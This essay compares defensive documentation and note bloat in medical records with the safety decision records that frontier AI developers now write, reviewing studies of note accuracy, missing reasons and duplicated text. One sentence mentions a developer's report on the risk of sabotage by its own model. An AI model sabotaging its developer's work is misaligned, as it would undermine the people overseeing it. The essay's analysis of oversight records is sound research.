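# Defensive documentation and note bloat in medicine, and what they suggest about AI safety records

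## What a clinical note is for, and what an AI safety decision record is

Clinical notes are the entries that doctors and other clinicians write in a patient's record each time they see the patient. They cover what the patient reported, what the clinician found, what the clinician thinks is wrong and what happens next. In the United States these notes have grown longer over the past few decades, and many doctors complain that the added text hides the information they need. Note bloat is their term for growth through repeated, imported or irrelevant text. One suspected cause is defensive documentation, which means recording, wording or leaving out something mainly to protect the author in case somebody later scrutinises the record.

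Companies that build the most capable AI models have recently come under a similar duty. They must record how they test a model for dangerous abilities and, increasingly, why they consider its risks acceptable. Will records required by law show how experts made their safety decisions? Medicine is a sensible place to look for an answer, because doctors have had such a duty for much longer and researchers have studied how it affected their notes, though a clinic and an AI company differ in many ways.

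### The parts of a note

Most American medical students learn to write a note in four parts: subjective, objective, assessment and plan (SOAP). The layout descends from the work of Lawrence Weed, a physician who argued in the 1960s for organising records around the patient's problems. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, puts symptoms the patient reports, such as stomach pain, under subjective, and signs the doctor finds, such as tenderness when pressing on the abdomen, under objective.

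The patient in this table is invented, and italics mark the lines that carry the doctor's judgment.

| Part | What belongs there | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | What the patient reports, and relevant history | Woman of 38, pain in left calf for three days, began the morning after a long hike. No chest pain, no breathlessness. Takes a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen. |
| Objective | Vital signs, examination, test results | Pulse 74, temperature 36.8 °C. Left calf tender. No swelling: both calves measure 37 cm. |
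| Assessment | What the author makes of all this | *Muscle strain most likely, given the hike. Blood clot in the leg less likely without swelling, but the pill raises the risk and a missed clot can kill, so examination alone is not enough to dismiss it.* |
| Plan | What the author will do | *Blood test for clotting today, ultrasound scan if the result is raised.* Rest and paracetamol. Return at once if the leg swells or breathing becomes difficult. |

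Two competent doctors who examined this woman would probably write much the same thing in the first two rows, but they might well differ in the third. One would send her home with painkillers and another would order the scan straight away. If the note contained only the plan, a colleague would know that the doctor had ordered a blood test, but would have to guess whether the doctor was really worried about a clot or just acting from habit.

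This is why the assessment matters so much to later readers. StatPearls says it should explain the decision in depth, list the possible diagnoses from most to least likely, explain that order, and include any that are unlikely but dangerous. It says the plan should give the reason for each test and, ideally, the next step for either result. Many physicians write the two parts together, problem by problem, according to the University of Washington's *Outpatient SOAP Notes*, a teaching text, and "assessment and plan" is now the usual name for the pair.

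The upper rows do show some of the doctor's judgment. The invented note includes "No breathlessness" because the doctor was considering a clot, which makes breathing hard if it travels to the lungs, and so asked about that symptom. The University of Washington text tells students to choose which findings to report, present or absent, with the possible diagnoses in mind. A reader who knows medicine can infer the doctor's worry from that choice, but not when the same line sits among twenty other negative answers that the doctor enters for every patient.

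### Who reads it

For most of its history, the clinical note had a small audience of its author, students and other doctors on the ward. *For Whom the Note Scrolls* (Wise, 2024) traces case records back to Egyptian papyri from about 2000 BC, which were used to teach apprentices. Daily logs on individual patients became normal only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, these logs began as purely administrative records, and the staff then found that preparing them was good training for young doctors.

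*Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century* (Kuhn, Basch and colleagues, 2015), a position paper of the American College of Physicians, describes how outsiders came to read clinical notes. At the start of the twentieth century, leading American hospitals introduced forms so that they could analyse their records and improve quality. Physicians complained that the forms left too little room for narrative, including their provisional diagnoses, speculations and uncertainties, and began writing in the margins and on the backs of the sheets. The conflict between people who want data they can count and people who want to explain their thinking therefore predates computers.

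Colleagues are still the first readers of a note, and they want different things from it. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* includes focus groups with hospital staff. Nurses and support staff said they liked detailed notes, which helped them follow the plan for the day and talk to families. They wanted more about where the patient would go after the hospital, and would happily have deleted the laboratory and radiology results sections. Among the people who wrote the notes, some treated a note as a billing document, some as a reminder to themselves, and some as a message to colleagues.

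Insurers and public payers want proof that doctors did the work they bill for. An auditor can check an operation against the surgeon's schedule, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, but auditors once had little evidence that a doctor had spent an hour thinking about a case except the doctor's word. Payment rules from 1995 and 1997 made the clinical note the evidence of that work.

In a lawsuit the parties can obtain the record, and courts trust an unaltered record written at the time more than anybody's memory. According to a position paper by Kuhn and colleagues, doctors were under pressure to write legibly and at greater length, to include the relevant positive and negative findings, and to say clearly what they were thinking and why they did or did not act. In principle, that is very close to what a colleague wants from a note. The paper reports disagreement about whether fear of a lawsuit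 actually produces such notes, with some people seeing better documentation in defensive notes and others seeing bloat.

Regulators and quality monitors need data they can add up across thousands of patients, so they ask for coded entries in fixed fields. A paragraph carefully explaining a clinician's doubts is of little use to them. *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* (Frayha, 2025) adds hospitals' own risk managers and malpractice lawyers to the list of people who read notes.

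Patients are the newest group of readers. Since April 2021, federal rules have given almost all of them quick online access to their clinicians' notes. They want to understand what the doctor thinks and what they are supposed to do, and they want to be described respectfully. *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* leaves open whether one note can suit such different readers, but gives some reasons for optimism. Wise is more doubtful and suggests separate plain-language summaries, but acknowledges that someone would have to write them.

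### The move to electronic records

Almost all of this writing now happens in an electronic health record, the software in which clinicians write, store and read patients' records. The change was fast. In 2008, 9% of American hospitals and 17% of office-based physicians had such a system, by the figures of the federal office for health information technology, ONC. In 2014 it was 76% and 51%, and in 2024 more than 99% and 91%. (ONC splices two measures here, a "basic" system in the early years and a "certified" one later, so small movements in the series mean little.)

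Public money drove much of the adoption of electronic health records. Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH) in February 2009 as part of the economic stimulus. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* explains that hospitals and physicians received subsidies if they adopted certified software and met a set of standards called Meaningful Use, and that from 2015 clinicians who did not take part lost some of their payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public insurance programmes. The subsidies came to more than $30 billion, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*.

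Hospitals might have bought the software anyway. To check, Julia Adler-Milstein and a colleague compared 4,268 hospitals that could claim the subsidy with 851 that could not, from 2008 to 2015. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that the yearly gain in adoption rose from 3.2% to 14.2% in the eligible group and from 0.1% to 3.3% in the other. Subtracting the second increase from the first attributes roughly 8 percentage points a year to the subsidy. The comparison is imperfect because the ineligible hospitals presumably did different kinds of work, but the gap is large.

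*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* says the requirements for Meaningful Use payments include recording specific patient data, using software to support decisions, exchanging information and reporting on quality. None of these concerns how well a note explains its author's thinking.

Software also removed an unintended limit on the length of notes. Frayha argues that the lack of space and the effort of writing by hand forced doctors to choose what deserved to go in. On a screen, one keystroke can add a whole block of laboratory results. Her essay somewhat understates the problems with paper, though. Kuhn and colleagues recall handwritten notes full of private abbreviations that other people struggled to understand, when they could read them at all, and Weed complained in 1968 that paper records were confusing, scattered and repetitious.

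### Safety frameworks and safety decision records

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. In practice, lawmakers identify these companies by the large amounts of computing power they use, as a California State Assembly analysis of the state's 2025 law does.

A safety framework is an AI company's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI. The practice began as voluntary but is now partly required by law. California's SB-53 requires certain developers to publish a framework and to post a report before they release a new model, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements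 for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold called "High" for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches it if it can give novices, meaning people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result.

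The framework sets the general rule, and a safety decision record documents one application of it, stating what the developer decided about a model's risk, on what evidence and for what reasons. Companies use various names for these records. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to documenting its justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. According to Williams and Freund, these reports go further than the company's earlier documents on each model because they assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for going ahead.

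In an invented case, a developer wants to release a new model and tests whether it could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The model scores 71% on a set of laboratory questions, and the company had decided in advance to investigate further at 70%. So it hires biologists, who spend a week trying to get useful help from the model. They report that it explains most steps well but gets two wrong, badly enough to stop a beginner. Some staff think the two errors settle the matter. Others expect that a cleverer user would work around them within a month. The advisory group recommends treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold and releasing it with filters that block dangerous requests, and the leadership agrees.

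The score and the biologists' findings correspond to the objective part of a clinical note, and the filters and the release correspond to the plan. The argument over how much two wrong steps matter corresponds to the assessment. A record could include every number and a full description of the filters and still leave out that argument.

Companies base real decisions on assessments like this one. OpenAI writes that its finding on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including test results, and that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid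 relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

A regulator, auditor or judge may have to check the decision without having been in the room. With access to the model, this person can repeat the laboratory questions and perhaps hire other biologists, but can't repeat the meeting. The checker can learn who objected, what answer they got, and which result the group trusted and which it discounted only from the record or the participants' memories, if at all. The checker even has to look up which rule was in force, since *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework.

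The developer also controls much of what the checker sees. Williams and Freund, writing about version 3.0 of that framework, object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic allowed for more independent review in April 2026, when it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside review of a Risk Report. The outside reviewer still starts from what the company chose to write in the report.

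Payment rules, template-driven software and fear of lawsuits made doctors' notes longer without making the reasoning behind them easier to recover. Frontier AI developers now write safety decision records under comparable pressures, for readers who may penalise them and with software that generates text with almost no effort. Their records will therefore tend to become longer and more formally complete, but an outside checker will still learn little from them about how the developers decided, unless somebody designs the rules and formats to prevent this.

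## When a record is faithful to the judgment behind it

Complaints about doctors' notes often mix several faults together. A note can contain false statements, leave out things that happened, give no reasons for the decision, or give reasons that had nothing to do with it. Each fault can occur without the others, so it helps to treat them as failures of four separate properties.

| Property | Question to ask | What a checker must compare the record with |
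|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Are the statements in the record true? | The visit, or a recording of it |
| Completeness | Does the record include what mattered? | The visit, plus some view of what mattered |
| Stated reasons | Does the record contain reasons for the decision? | Nothing else: reading it is enough |
| Operative reasons | Did those reasons in fact lead to the decision? | The author's thinking at the time |

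Here, a record is faithful if a later reader can recover from it the considerations that actually led to the decision, including doubts and dissent. Faithfulness depends mostly on the last row. A record can contain a factual error and still be faithful. If a doctor mismeasures a swollen calf and relies on the wrong figure, a note with that figure is faithful because it shows what the doctor based the decision on.

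### Three hard cases

Suppose the doctor in the invented case of the woman with the sore calf, whose contraceptive pill raises her risk of a blood clot, records every finding correctly, writes "calf pain" as the assessment and orders the clotting test. Anyone who checked the note against a film of the visit would find nothing wrong. But a colleague who takes over the next morning, when the result comes back slightly raised, still has to guess how worried the doctor was. Additional accurate details, such as a second pulse reading, would not help.

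Suppose the doctor works in a clinic that runs the clotting test on every sore calf, and ordered it without thinking. Two days later a scan shows a clot. The doctor then writes up the visit with the same careful assessment as in the original example. Every sentence is true and the reasoning is good, but the doctor did none of that reasoning before ordering the test. The doctor need not be dishonest, since someone who knows how a case turned out can easily come to remember having expected it.

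If the reasons are sound, this hardly matters to the colleague who now has to treat the clot, but it matters a great deal to somebody who wants to know whether this doctor can be trusted to spot the next one. In a clinic without the routine test, the same doctor might have sent the woman home.

A late note is not always a rationalisation. Doctors often write up a visit hours afterwards, and trainees in particular often work out what they think while writing the assessment. If the note is written before the decision, the reasoning in it may well be what led to that decision. Readers should be suspicious of reasons that first appear after the decision, and more suspicious of those that first appear after the outcome.

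In the last case the care is good and the record is poor. The woman mentions that she stopped the pill a year ago and gets the same pain after every long hike. The doctor considers a clot, sensibly dismisses it and writes "Muscle strain, rest." A doctor who had never thought of a clot would have written the same three words. A checker with only the note must either give both doctors the benefit of the doubt or blame both. The doctor can't avoid this by writing down every reason for every decision, because there are too many in a clinic day.

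### Notes compared with the visits

A researcher can test a note's accuracy and completeness directly by sitting in on the visit. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), trained observers shadowed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 visits in two teaching-hospital emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. The observers ticked off each step of the physical examination while audio recorders ran. The physicians believed they were in a time-and-motion study. The researchers then checked the physical examination section of each note and the symptom review, in which a doctor asks about one body system after another (heart, lungs, skin and so on).

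In the symptom review, the physicians documented a median of 14 body systems, and the recordings supported 5. Overall, observation corroborated 38.5% of the documented symptom groups (755 of 1,961) and 53.2% of the body systems documented in the examination (760 of 1,429).

The 38.5% depends partly on one stock sentence. In 97 notes, the physician wrote that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent, and the researchers counted this as a claim to have covered all 14 body systems. Without that sentence, the share rises to 54.2%, about the same as for the examination. The rest of the scoring favoured the physicians. When a symptom could belong to more than one body system, the researchers assigned it so as to raise the number of systems observed and lower the number documented.

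The false entries were spread unevenly. Berdahl and colleagues grouped some of the visits by the patient's complaint and counted how often the physician had documented an examination that nobody saw.

| Patient's complaint | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
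| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When a patient came in with belly pain, the entry about the belly was nearly always real, while the entry about the ears was usually made up. This is somewhat reassuring about the care but less so about the record, because a true "normal" and a false one look the same. An outsider has to know which findings were relevant to the complaint before knowing which to believe.

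Nine physicians from one training programme are a small basis for general claims. Twelve had enrolled, but three withdrew over privacy concerns when they learned the study's real purpose. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, who may have missed things an experienced doctor does at a glance, and nobody watched when a physician went back to a patient alone. Berdahl and colleagues suspected prefilled text as a cause but could not isolate its effect. They also looked only at symptoms and examinations, parts of the note that contain little of a doctor's reasoning. In *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation* (2020), they concluded that research on how physicians behave should not rely on documentation alone.

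*Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* reviews older comparisons of records with observed or recorded visits, which suggest a different balance of faults. In one comparison, the records often omitted advice that doctors had given, showing only 31% of the occasions when they advised on smoking and 29% of those when they advised on alcohol, compared with 83% for blood pressure measurements. The records almost never included such advice when doctors had not given it. Software may not explain the change, because a short talk about smoking is very different to document from a 14-part symptom review, and other comparisons in the same review found more false entries.

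For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) filmed 49 entire appointments with 11 clinicians at five primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Pairs of reviewers then compared a transcript of each visit with the note. Only 15 notes (31%) fully covered the medical issues that the patient had brought up, and 22 (45%) fully covered the patient's psychosocial concerns, which would include trouble affording food. By contrast, 45 notes (92%) covered the psychosocial topics that the clinician had raised. Nearly half of the notes also contained information or observations that reviewers could not verify from the transcript.

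Weiner and colleagues write that most issues raised by patients were absent from the notes, which is a little stronger than their count supports. They marked a note down if it left out one or more aspects of the visit, so a note that covered four issues and missed a fifth counted as a failure. Information that could not be verified is also not necessarily false, because a clinician who silently looks at a rash leaves nothing in a transcript. The researchers say they counted only information they would have expected to find in the transcript, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

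The scores these notes received may be the most useful result for anyone who plans to inspect records. The reviewers, who had the transcripts, rated the notes from 1 to 5 with a standard instrument for note quality. The averages were 4.5 for comprehensibility, 4.2 for organisation, 4.1 for synthesis, 4.0 for accuracy and 3.7 for thoroughness. The accuracy score is rather generous given that almost half the notes contained something unverifiable, and a reader without the transcript would have had even less reason to mark them down. Nearly all the notes (45 of 49) ended with an assessment and plan, but only one gave the severity or status of every condition it listed, and 19 did so for none.

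This study is small too. The clinicians volunteered and knew about the cameras, and Veterans Affairs has its own software and mostly male patients. The researchers ran no significance tests and didn't ask the clinicians whether they were aware of their omissions. In an earlier study that Weiner and colleagues cite, actors with hidden recorders visited 36 physicians. The notes from those 105 visits omitted 455 findings and included 181 false ones, so the general pattern doesn't seem to be an artefact of filming.

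None of this is directly about reasons. The closest to a direct comparison for those comes from surgery, where a senior doctor decides at the bedside and a junior doctor writes the notes. In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 bedside encounters on surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and split the talk into discussion points. A point was major if leaving it out would probably harm the patient's progress or delay discharge, and minor if the omission would do little or no harm. The notes correctly recorded 67.6% of the major points and 55.0% of the minor ones. They omitted 28.3% of the major points and 40.6% of the minor ones, and recorded the rest incorrectly.

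The panel of surgeons, junior doctors, academics and lay people who wrote those definitions gave, as their example of a minor point, a doctor saying aloud how a decision was reached, as opposed to the decision itself. So they thought a note could leave out spoken reasoning without much harm. The minor class also contains other things, so 55.0% is only the closest available figure for how often reasons make it into the note.

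In one example, a surgeon said that the urinary drain should come out because every line into the body is a possible source of infection. The junior doctor wrote that the catheter and drain were to stay in. If the note had included the surgeon's reason, the contradiction would have been obvious to the next reader.

Junior doctors' accuracy on major points ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, and their experience did not explain the difference. Treloar and colleagues did not check whether the omissions harmed anyone.

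### When nobody wrote a reason down

High blood pressure is useful for studying reasons missing from the record because it is measured as a number, guidelines define when to act on it, and a doctor who does nothing has usually either decided not to act or failed to decide. *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients* (Lee, Anastos-Wallen and colleagues, 2022) draws on a trial at a Philadelphia family practice in which patients texted in their home readings. A coordinator alerted clinicians through the electronic health record when at least three of a patient's last ten readings were above target or a single one was very high.

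The trial produced 552 alerts about 162 patients. Clinicians acted on 343 of the alerts and left care unchanged after 209. In 13 of those 209 cases, they wrote that the pressure had been under control at a recent visit or that an upcoming appointment could deal with it. They gave no reason in the other 196 cases, of which 130 had no written response and 66 had only an acknowledgment of the alert.

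Two physicians then read the surrounding records to work out why nothing had changed. They found a plausible clinical reason in 106 of the 196 cases (54.1%). Some readings were close to target, some were falling, and some patients had just started a new drug that needed time to work. In the other 90 cases, the records didn't contain enough information to tell.

That 54.1% is best read as an upper limit on how often the records revealed a reason, because where the two physicians disagreed, Lee and colleagues sided with the one who had found a rationale. More seriously, nobody asked the clinicians what they had been thinking, and the researchers could not confirm that the clinicians had opened every alert. If a clinician never saw an alert and the readings happened to be falling, the reviewers would have found a sensible reason for a decision that nobody made. The reviewers may also have missed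 real reasons, since some of the 90 unexplained cases may rest on a phone call or on something the clinician knew about the patient.

In the study, reasons were also harder to read from the record than actions. The two physicians agreed closely on whether the clinicians had acted, with a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Their kappa was 0.45 when they classified the documented reasons for leaving care unchanged.

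Some of the 196 silences may have been reasonable, since these were inbox messages, often with no visit attached, and a clinician may reasonably move on from a reading two points above target. Visits ought to leave more of a record. Chapman, Polgreen and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Associated With Discussing High Blood Pressure Readings in Clinical Notes*, used a text search on the notes from 61,739 outpatient visits in Iowa where the patient had a high reading and no earlier diagnosis of hypertension. Only 31% of the visits had a note that discussed the reading. The share was about 70% in primary care and internal medicine, 91% in kidney clinics and under 2% in audiology.

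The audiologists were testing hearing and presumably had not considered whether to treat the blood pressure. In primary care the missing 30% are harder to interpret. The odds that a note discussed blood pressure were about a quarter as high for patients with six or more other conditions as for patients with none, which suggests that doctors were busy with more pressing problems. Leaving the blood pressure for another day might have been a good decision for many of these patients, but the text search could detect only whether a note mentioned the subject.

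Other researchers have looked for the reasons and found the same gap. *Barriers to Optimal Clinician Guideline Adherence* examined the records of patients with severely raised blood pressure whose clinicians had not started or strengthened drug treatment, and sorted the cases by what seemed to have happened. The categories included patients preferring not to take the drugs, clinicians leaving the matter to somebody else, and doubts about the measurement. The most common category, both for patients not yet on drugs and for those already taking them, was "did not address".

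### Scoring the written reasoning

When a doctor does write an assessment, other doctors can score it. The scoring sheets, or rubrics, list the elements that good written reasoning should contain and award points for each. Kotwal, Klimpl and colleagues (2019), in *Documentation of Clinical Reasoning in Admission Notes of Hospitalists*, built one called CRANAPL for the notes that doctors write when they admit a patient to hospital. Six of its nine items concern the medical problem:

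- a concise summary of the patient's problem
- the leading diagnosis
- any uncertainty about it
- the alternative diagnoses
- the plan for further tests
- the plan for treatment

The other three cover how long the patient will probably stay, whether they may need more intensive care, and where they will go afterwards.

Two of the researchers scored 285 notes by 120 hospital doctors in Maryland. The notes averaged 6.4 points overall, with averages of 7.4 and 6.6 at two academic hospitals and 5.2 at a community hospital. The scorers agreed well with each other, and higher totals went with a better overall impression of the reasoning. A rubric like this can therefore measure stated reasons with some consistency, which the blood pressure reviewers did not achieve when they classified reasons without such a guide.

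A similar tool, Revised-IDEA, scores notes out of ten. It gives up to four points for a summary that interprets the case, and up to two each for a ranked list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the leading one and an explanation of the alternatives. Its developers, physicians at New York University, tried it on 252 admission notes by trainees and counted scores of six or more as high quality. By that standard, 134 notes (53%) were high quality.

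The 53% depends partly on the judges' expectations, because the developers set the bar using a method that takes into account what share of notes the judges are willing to fail. It also depends on the weighting, since a note with full marks for its summary and ranked list reaches six points without any explanation. The average scores suggest that this is a practical concern. Trainees earned 3.4 of the four points for the summary, but only 0.9 of two for explaining the leading diagnosis and 0.5 of two for explaining the alternatives.

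Schaye (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, left out the summary and scored only the parts that involve choosing between diagnoses. The notes came from trainees at New York University (NYU) and the University of Cincinnati. The table gives the share of notes that earned the top score on each part.

| Notes | Specific diagnoses, explicitly ranked | Reasoning explained |
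|---|---|---|
| NYU, 2020–21 (700 notes) | 62% | 53% |
| NYU, 2023 (155 notes) | 35% | 40% |
| Cincinnati, 2020–21 (450 notes) | 39% | 41% |
| Cincinnati, 2023 (92 notes) | 48% | 47% |

By this measure, roughly half of the notes explain their reasoning well, though the true share could be much higher or lower. The drop at NYU is too large to be due to chance alone, but a different mix of patients or trainees could explain it, as could raters becoming stricter. Scores at Cincinnati rose over the same period, so it would be rash to infer a trend from either site.

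Schaye's aim was to automate the scoring so that trainees would get more feedback. In one of the programs for scoring the list of diagnoses, software first picks out the relevant phrases, then a very simple final step counts the different diagnoses and checks for words that rank them. A note with fewer than two diagnoses gets zero, and a note with two or more plus some ranking language gets the top score. At Cincinnati this program beat the alternatives and matched the human scores fairly well, with results between 0.74 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

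A counting rule can do this because the score depends only on the words in the note. The human raters of Revised-IDEA, who were its developers, were in much the same position. They read the assessment and plan without the rest of the patient's chart, and judged whether the author had demonstrated reasoning, not whether it was correct. Suppose such a rater read two copies of the paragraph about the sore calf, one by a doctor who weighed the risk of a clot before ordering the test and one by a doctor who ordered it from habit and wrote the paragraph after the scan. The rater would have to give both the same score because the words are identical. Better items or stricter raters would not change this, since the text doesn't show how the two doctors differed. An author who knows the rubric can also write whatever earns points, including ranked alternatives and expressions of doubt.

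Evidence about the reasons a clinician actually acted on therefore has to come from outside the finished note. Recordings such as those from the surgical wards capture reasons that people say aloud before anyone knows the outcome, but miss the ones they keep to themselves. Researchers can also ask clinicians at the moment of decision. *Identifying Barriers to Hypertension Guideline Adherence Using Clinician Feedback* analysed comments from 46 clinicians, who gave feedback on 368 visits during a trial of software that recommended blood pressure treatment on screen. Asking then leaves little time for hindsight, although a clinician who turns down a recommendation may still type the most respectable reason instead of the true one.

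A checker can also compare someone's decisions across many cases. If the pill explains why the doctor ordered the clotting test, the same doctor should order the test less often for women who have the same sore calf but don't take the pill. A busy clinic sees enough of these patients to make the comparison. A company that trains AI models makes perhaps a handful of major release decisions a year, each about a different model and based on different evidence, so an outside checker could learn much less this way about the reasons for any one decision.

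## Note bloat: how much longer notes became, and with what text

Some notes are long because the patient has more problems to record. If the woman with the sore calf had also had diabetes, a kidney transplant and a new rash, her doctor would have needed more words, and a colleague would have wanted to read them. A word count doesn't distinguish that kind of length from bloat, so researchers usually pair it with another measure, such as the share of a note that repeats an earlier one or the share that the author typed.

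Those measures don't quite capture bloat either. A penicillin allergy warning should appear in the note for every visit, even though it repeats earlier notes. Blood results are new each morning, but if the software imports forty of them, the two that matter are easy to miss.

### Tracing text to its source

Electronic health records log how text got into a note. Software from Epic, a large American vendor, sorts every character by origin into one of twelve categories, which researchers usually merge into three. Typed text is what the author entered by keyboard or dictation. Copied text is what the author pasted from elsewhere in the record. Templated text is what the software filled in, including imported data such as test results.

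Tracing the source of each sentence in a note is harder than counting characters. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) used a database that lists the templates and earlier notes an author drew on but doesn't mark the passages taken from them. A program compares the finished note with each listed source, finds the longest stretch of text they share, and repeats the search on the remaining text. Editing can obscure where inserted text begins and ends, and some notes have no log of their sources, so the program also looks for passages that recur across many notes. In 100 hand-labelled notes, it found 86% of the characters in the longer templated passages.

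The log records keystrokes, which are a poor measure of thought. It counts no original text when a doctor carefully rereads yesterday's assessment and pastes it in unchanged, but it counts 25 characters when a doctor types the stock phrase "patient seen and examined".

Two studies measured how much of the text in notes repeated earlier text. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) compared each note with the patient's previous note by the same author and calculated the share of words that appeared in the same order in both. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) checked every sequence of ten consecutive words in each note. If the same sequence occurred anywhere earlier in that patient's record, regardless of who wrote it, all ten words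 counted as duplicate.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose a doctor pastes a twelve-word sentence between two new ones and changes its sixth word. Every ten-word window now contains either the changed word or some of the new text, so the window method finds no duplication. Lining up the two notes would probably show eleven repeated words. Neither method detects paraphrased text.

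### Ten years of outpatient notes

Rule and colleagues measured the length of 2,704,800 notes from outpatient visits in 46 specialties at Oregon Health & Science University between 2009 and 2018. The university had used the same electronic health record since 2005–06, so a switch from paper can't explain any change in note length over that period. The first two rows of the table give the study's medians, and the other two are calculated by multiplying those medians.

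| | 2009 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 401 words | 642 words | +241 words |
| Redundancy | 47.9% | 58.8% | +10.9 points |
| Repeated text | about 192 words | about 377 words | +185 words |
| New text | about 209 words | about 265 words | +56 words |

Roughly three-quarters of the added words repeated the previous note. New text grew too, by about a quarter, which doesn't fit the simplest explanation of note bloat, that doctors stop writing and start pasting. In 2018, a reader looking for what had changed since the last visit had somewhat more new text to find, among nearly twice as much old text.

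Multiplying median note length by median redundancy gives only a rough estimate of the median amount of repeated text, and here the two medians come from different sets of notes. Rule and colleagues could compute redundancy only for the 1,052,445 notes whose author had also written the patient's previous note in that specialty. First-visit notes tend to be longer and have no earlier note to repeat, so they raise the length but are left out of the redundancy figure. The direction of both changes is probably right, but the exact word counts are not very reliable.

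New text can also include words the doctor didn't write. In 2018 the average note was 29.4% typed, 14.7% copied and 55.9% templated. For a 642-word note, that is about 189 typed words, fewer than the 265 new ones, so some of the new text was presumably fresh test results and other imports. The log covered only 2017 and 2018, so we can't tell whether doctors in these clinics typed more or less than they did in 2009.

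Rule and colleagues also found that clinicians who had joined the university more recently wrote longer notes. By their model, a clinician who joined in 2018 would write notes about 26% longer than those a similar colleague who joined in 2005 wrote in the same year. They could not explain this difference. Longer notes were not always more repetitive, since trainees' notes were also about 26% longer than other people's but 7 percentage points less redundant.

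Those figures come from one university and stop in 2018. *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.7 billion outpatient notes from 384 organisations. The average note grew by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, from 4,628 to 5,002 characters, although new payment rules in 2021 aimed to reduce documentation. About 40% of clinicians shortened their notes, though. Organisations whose notes grew noticeably had increased their use of copying. Average writing time fell over the same period, from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes a note. The data come from Epic, a records vendor, and cover its own customers, but a vendor has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

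AI scribes, which draft a note from the conversation during the visit, have had mixed effects on note length. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) reports that emergency notes were about 690 characters shorter with a scribe, but *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (2025) found that notes were longer in some earlier studies.

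### Which parts of the note change

Repetition matters more in some parts of a note than in others. In one study of consecutive pairs of eye-clinic notes, less than a quarter of the words changed between visits. The plan changed the most, but the assessment and plan, where doctors record their judgment, together made up only a small fraction of notes that averaged 1,182 words.

*Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* examined daily notes from two teaching hospitals and found that the median note was 66% similar to the one from the day before. The assessment and plan was the longest section, at about 500 words out of 886. Note writers often copied the previous day's assessment into the new note and added to it, so the section grew throughout the patient's stay. These notes contain plenty of clinical judgment, but readers must work out which parts are current. In one note,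 the plan still included an MRI scan whose results already appeared elsewhere in the note.

This habit can be useful because it keeps the reasons for Monday's decision in view on Friday, when a doctor who has never met the patient may need them. It also usually seems to do little direct harm. Physicians who checked the repeated text for danger found minimal or some risk in 23 of 88 pairs of notes, mostly minimal, and no major risk in any.

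### The reading load

Steinkamp and colleagues analysed every electronic note about adult patients in the Penn Medicine health system from 2015 to 2020, more than 104 million in total. Of the 33 billion words in these notes, 50.1% duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Slightly over half of the duplicated text came from the same author, and the rest came from someone else.

Among common types of physician note, the reported share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise is probably an artefact, because the collection begins in January 2015, so a note from that spring had few earlier notes to match, and because Penn's hospitals changed software during the period. The overall figure of 50.1% understates duplication, since it misses anything copied from before 2015.

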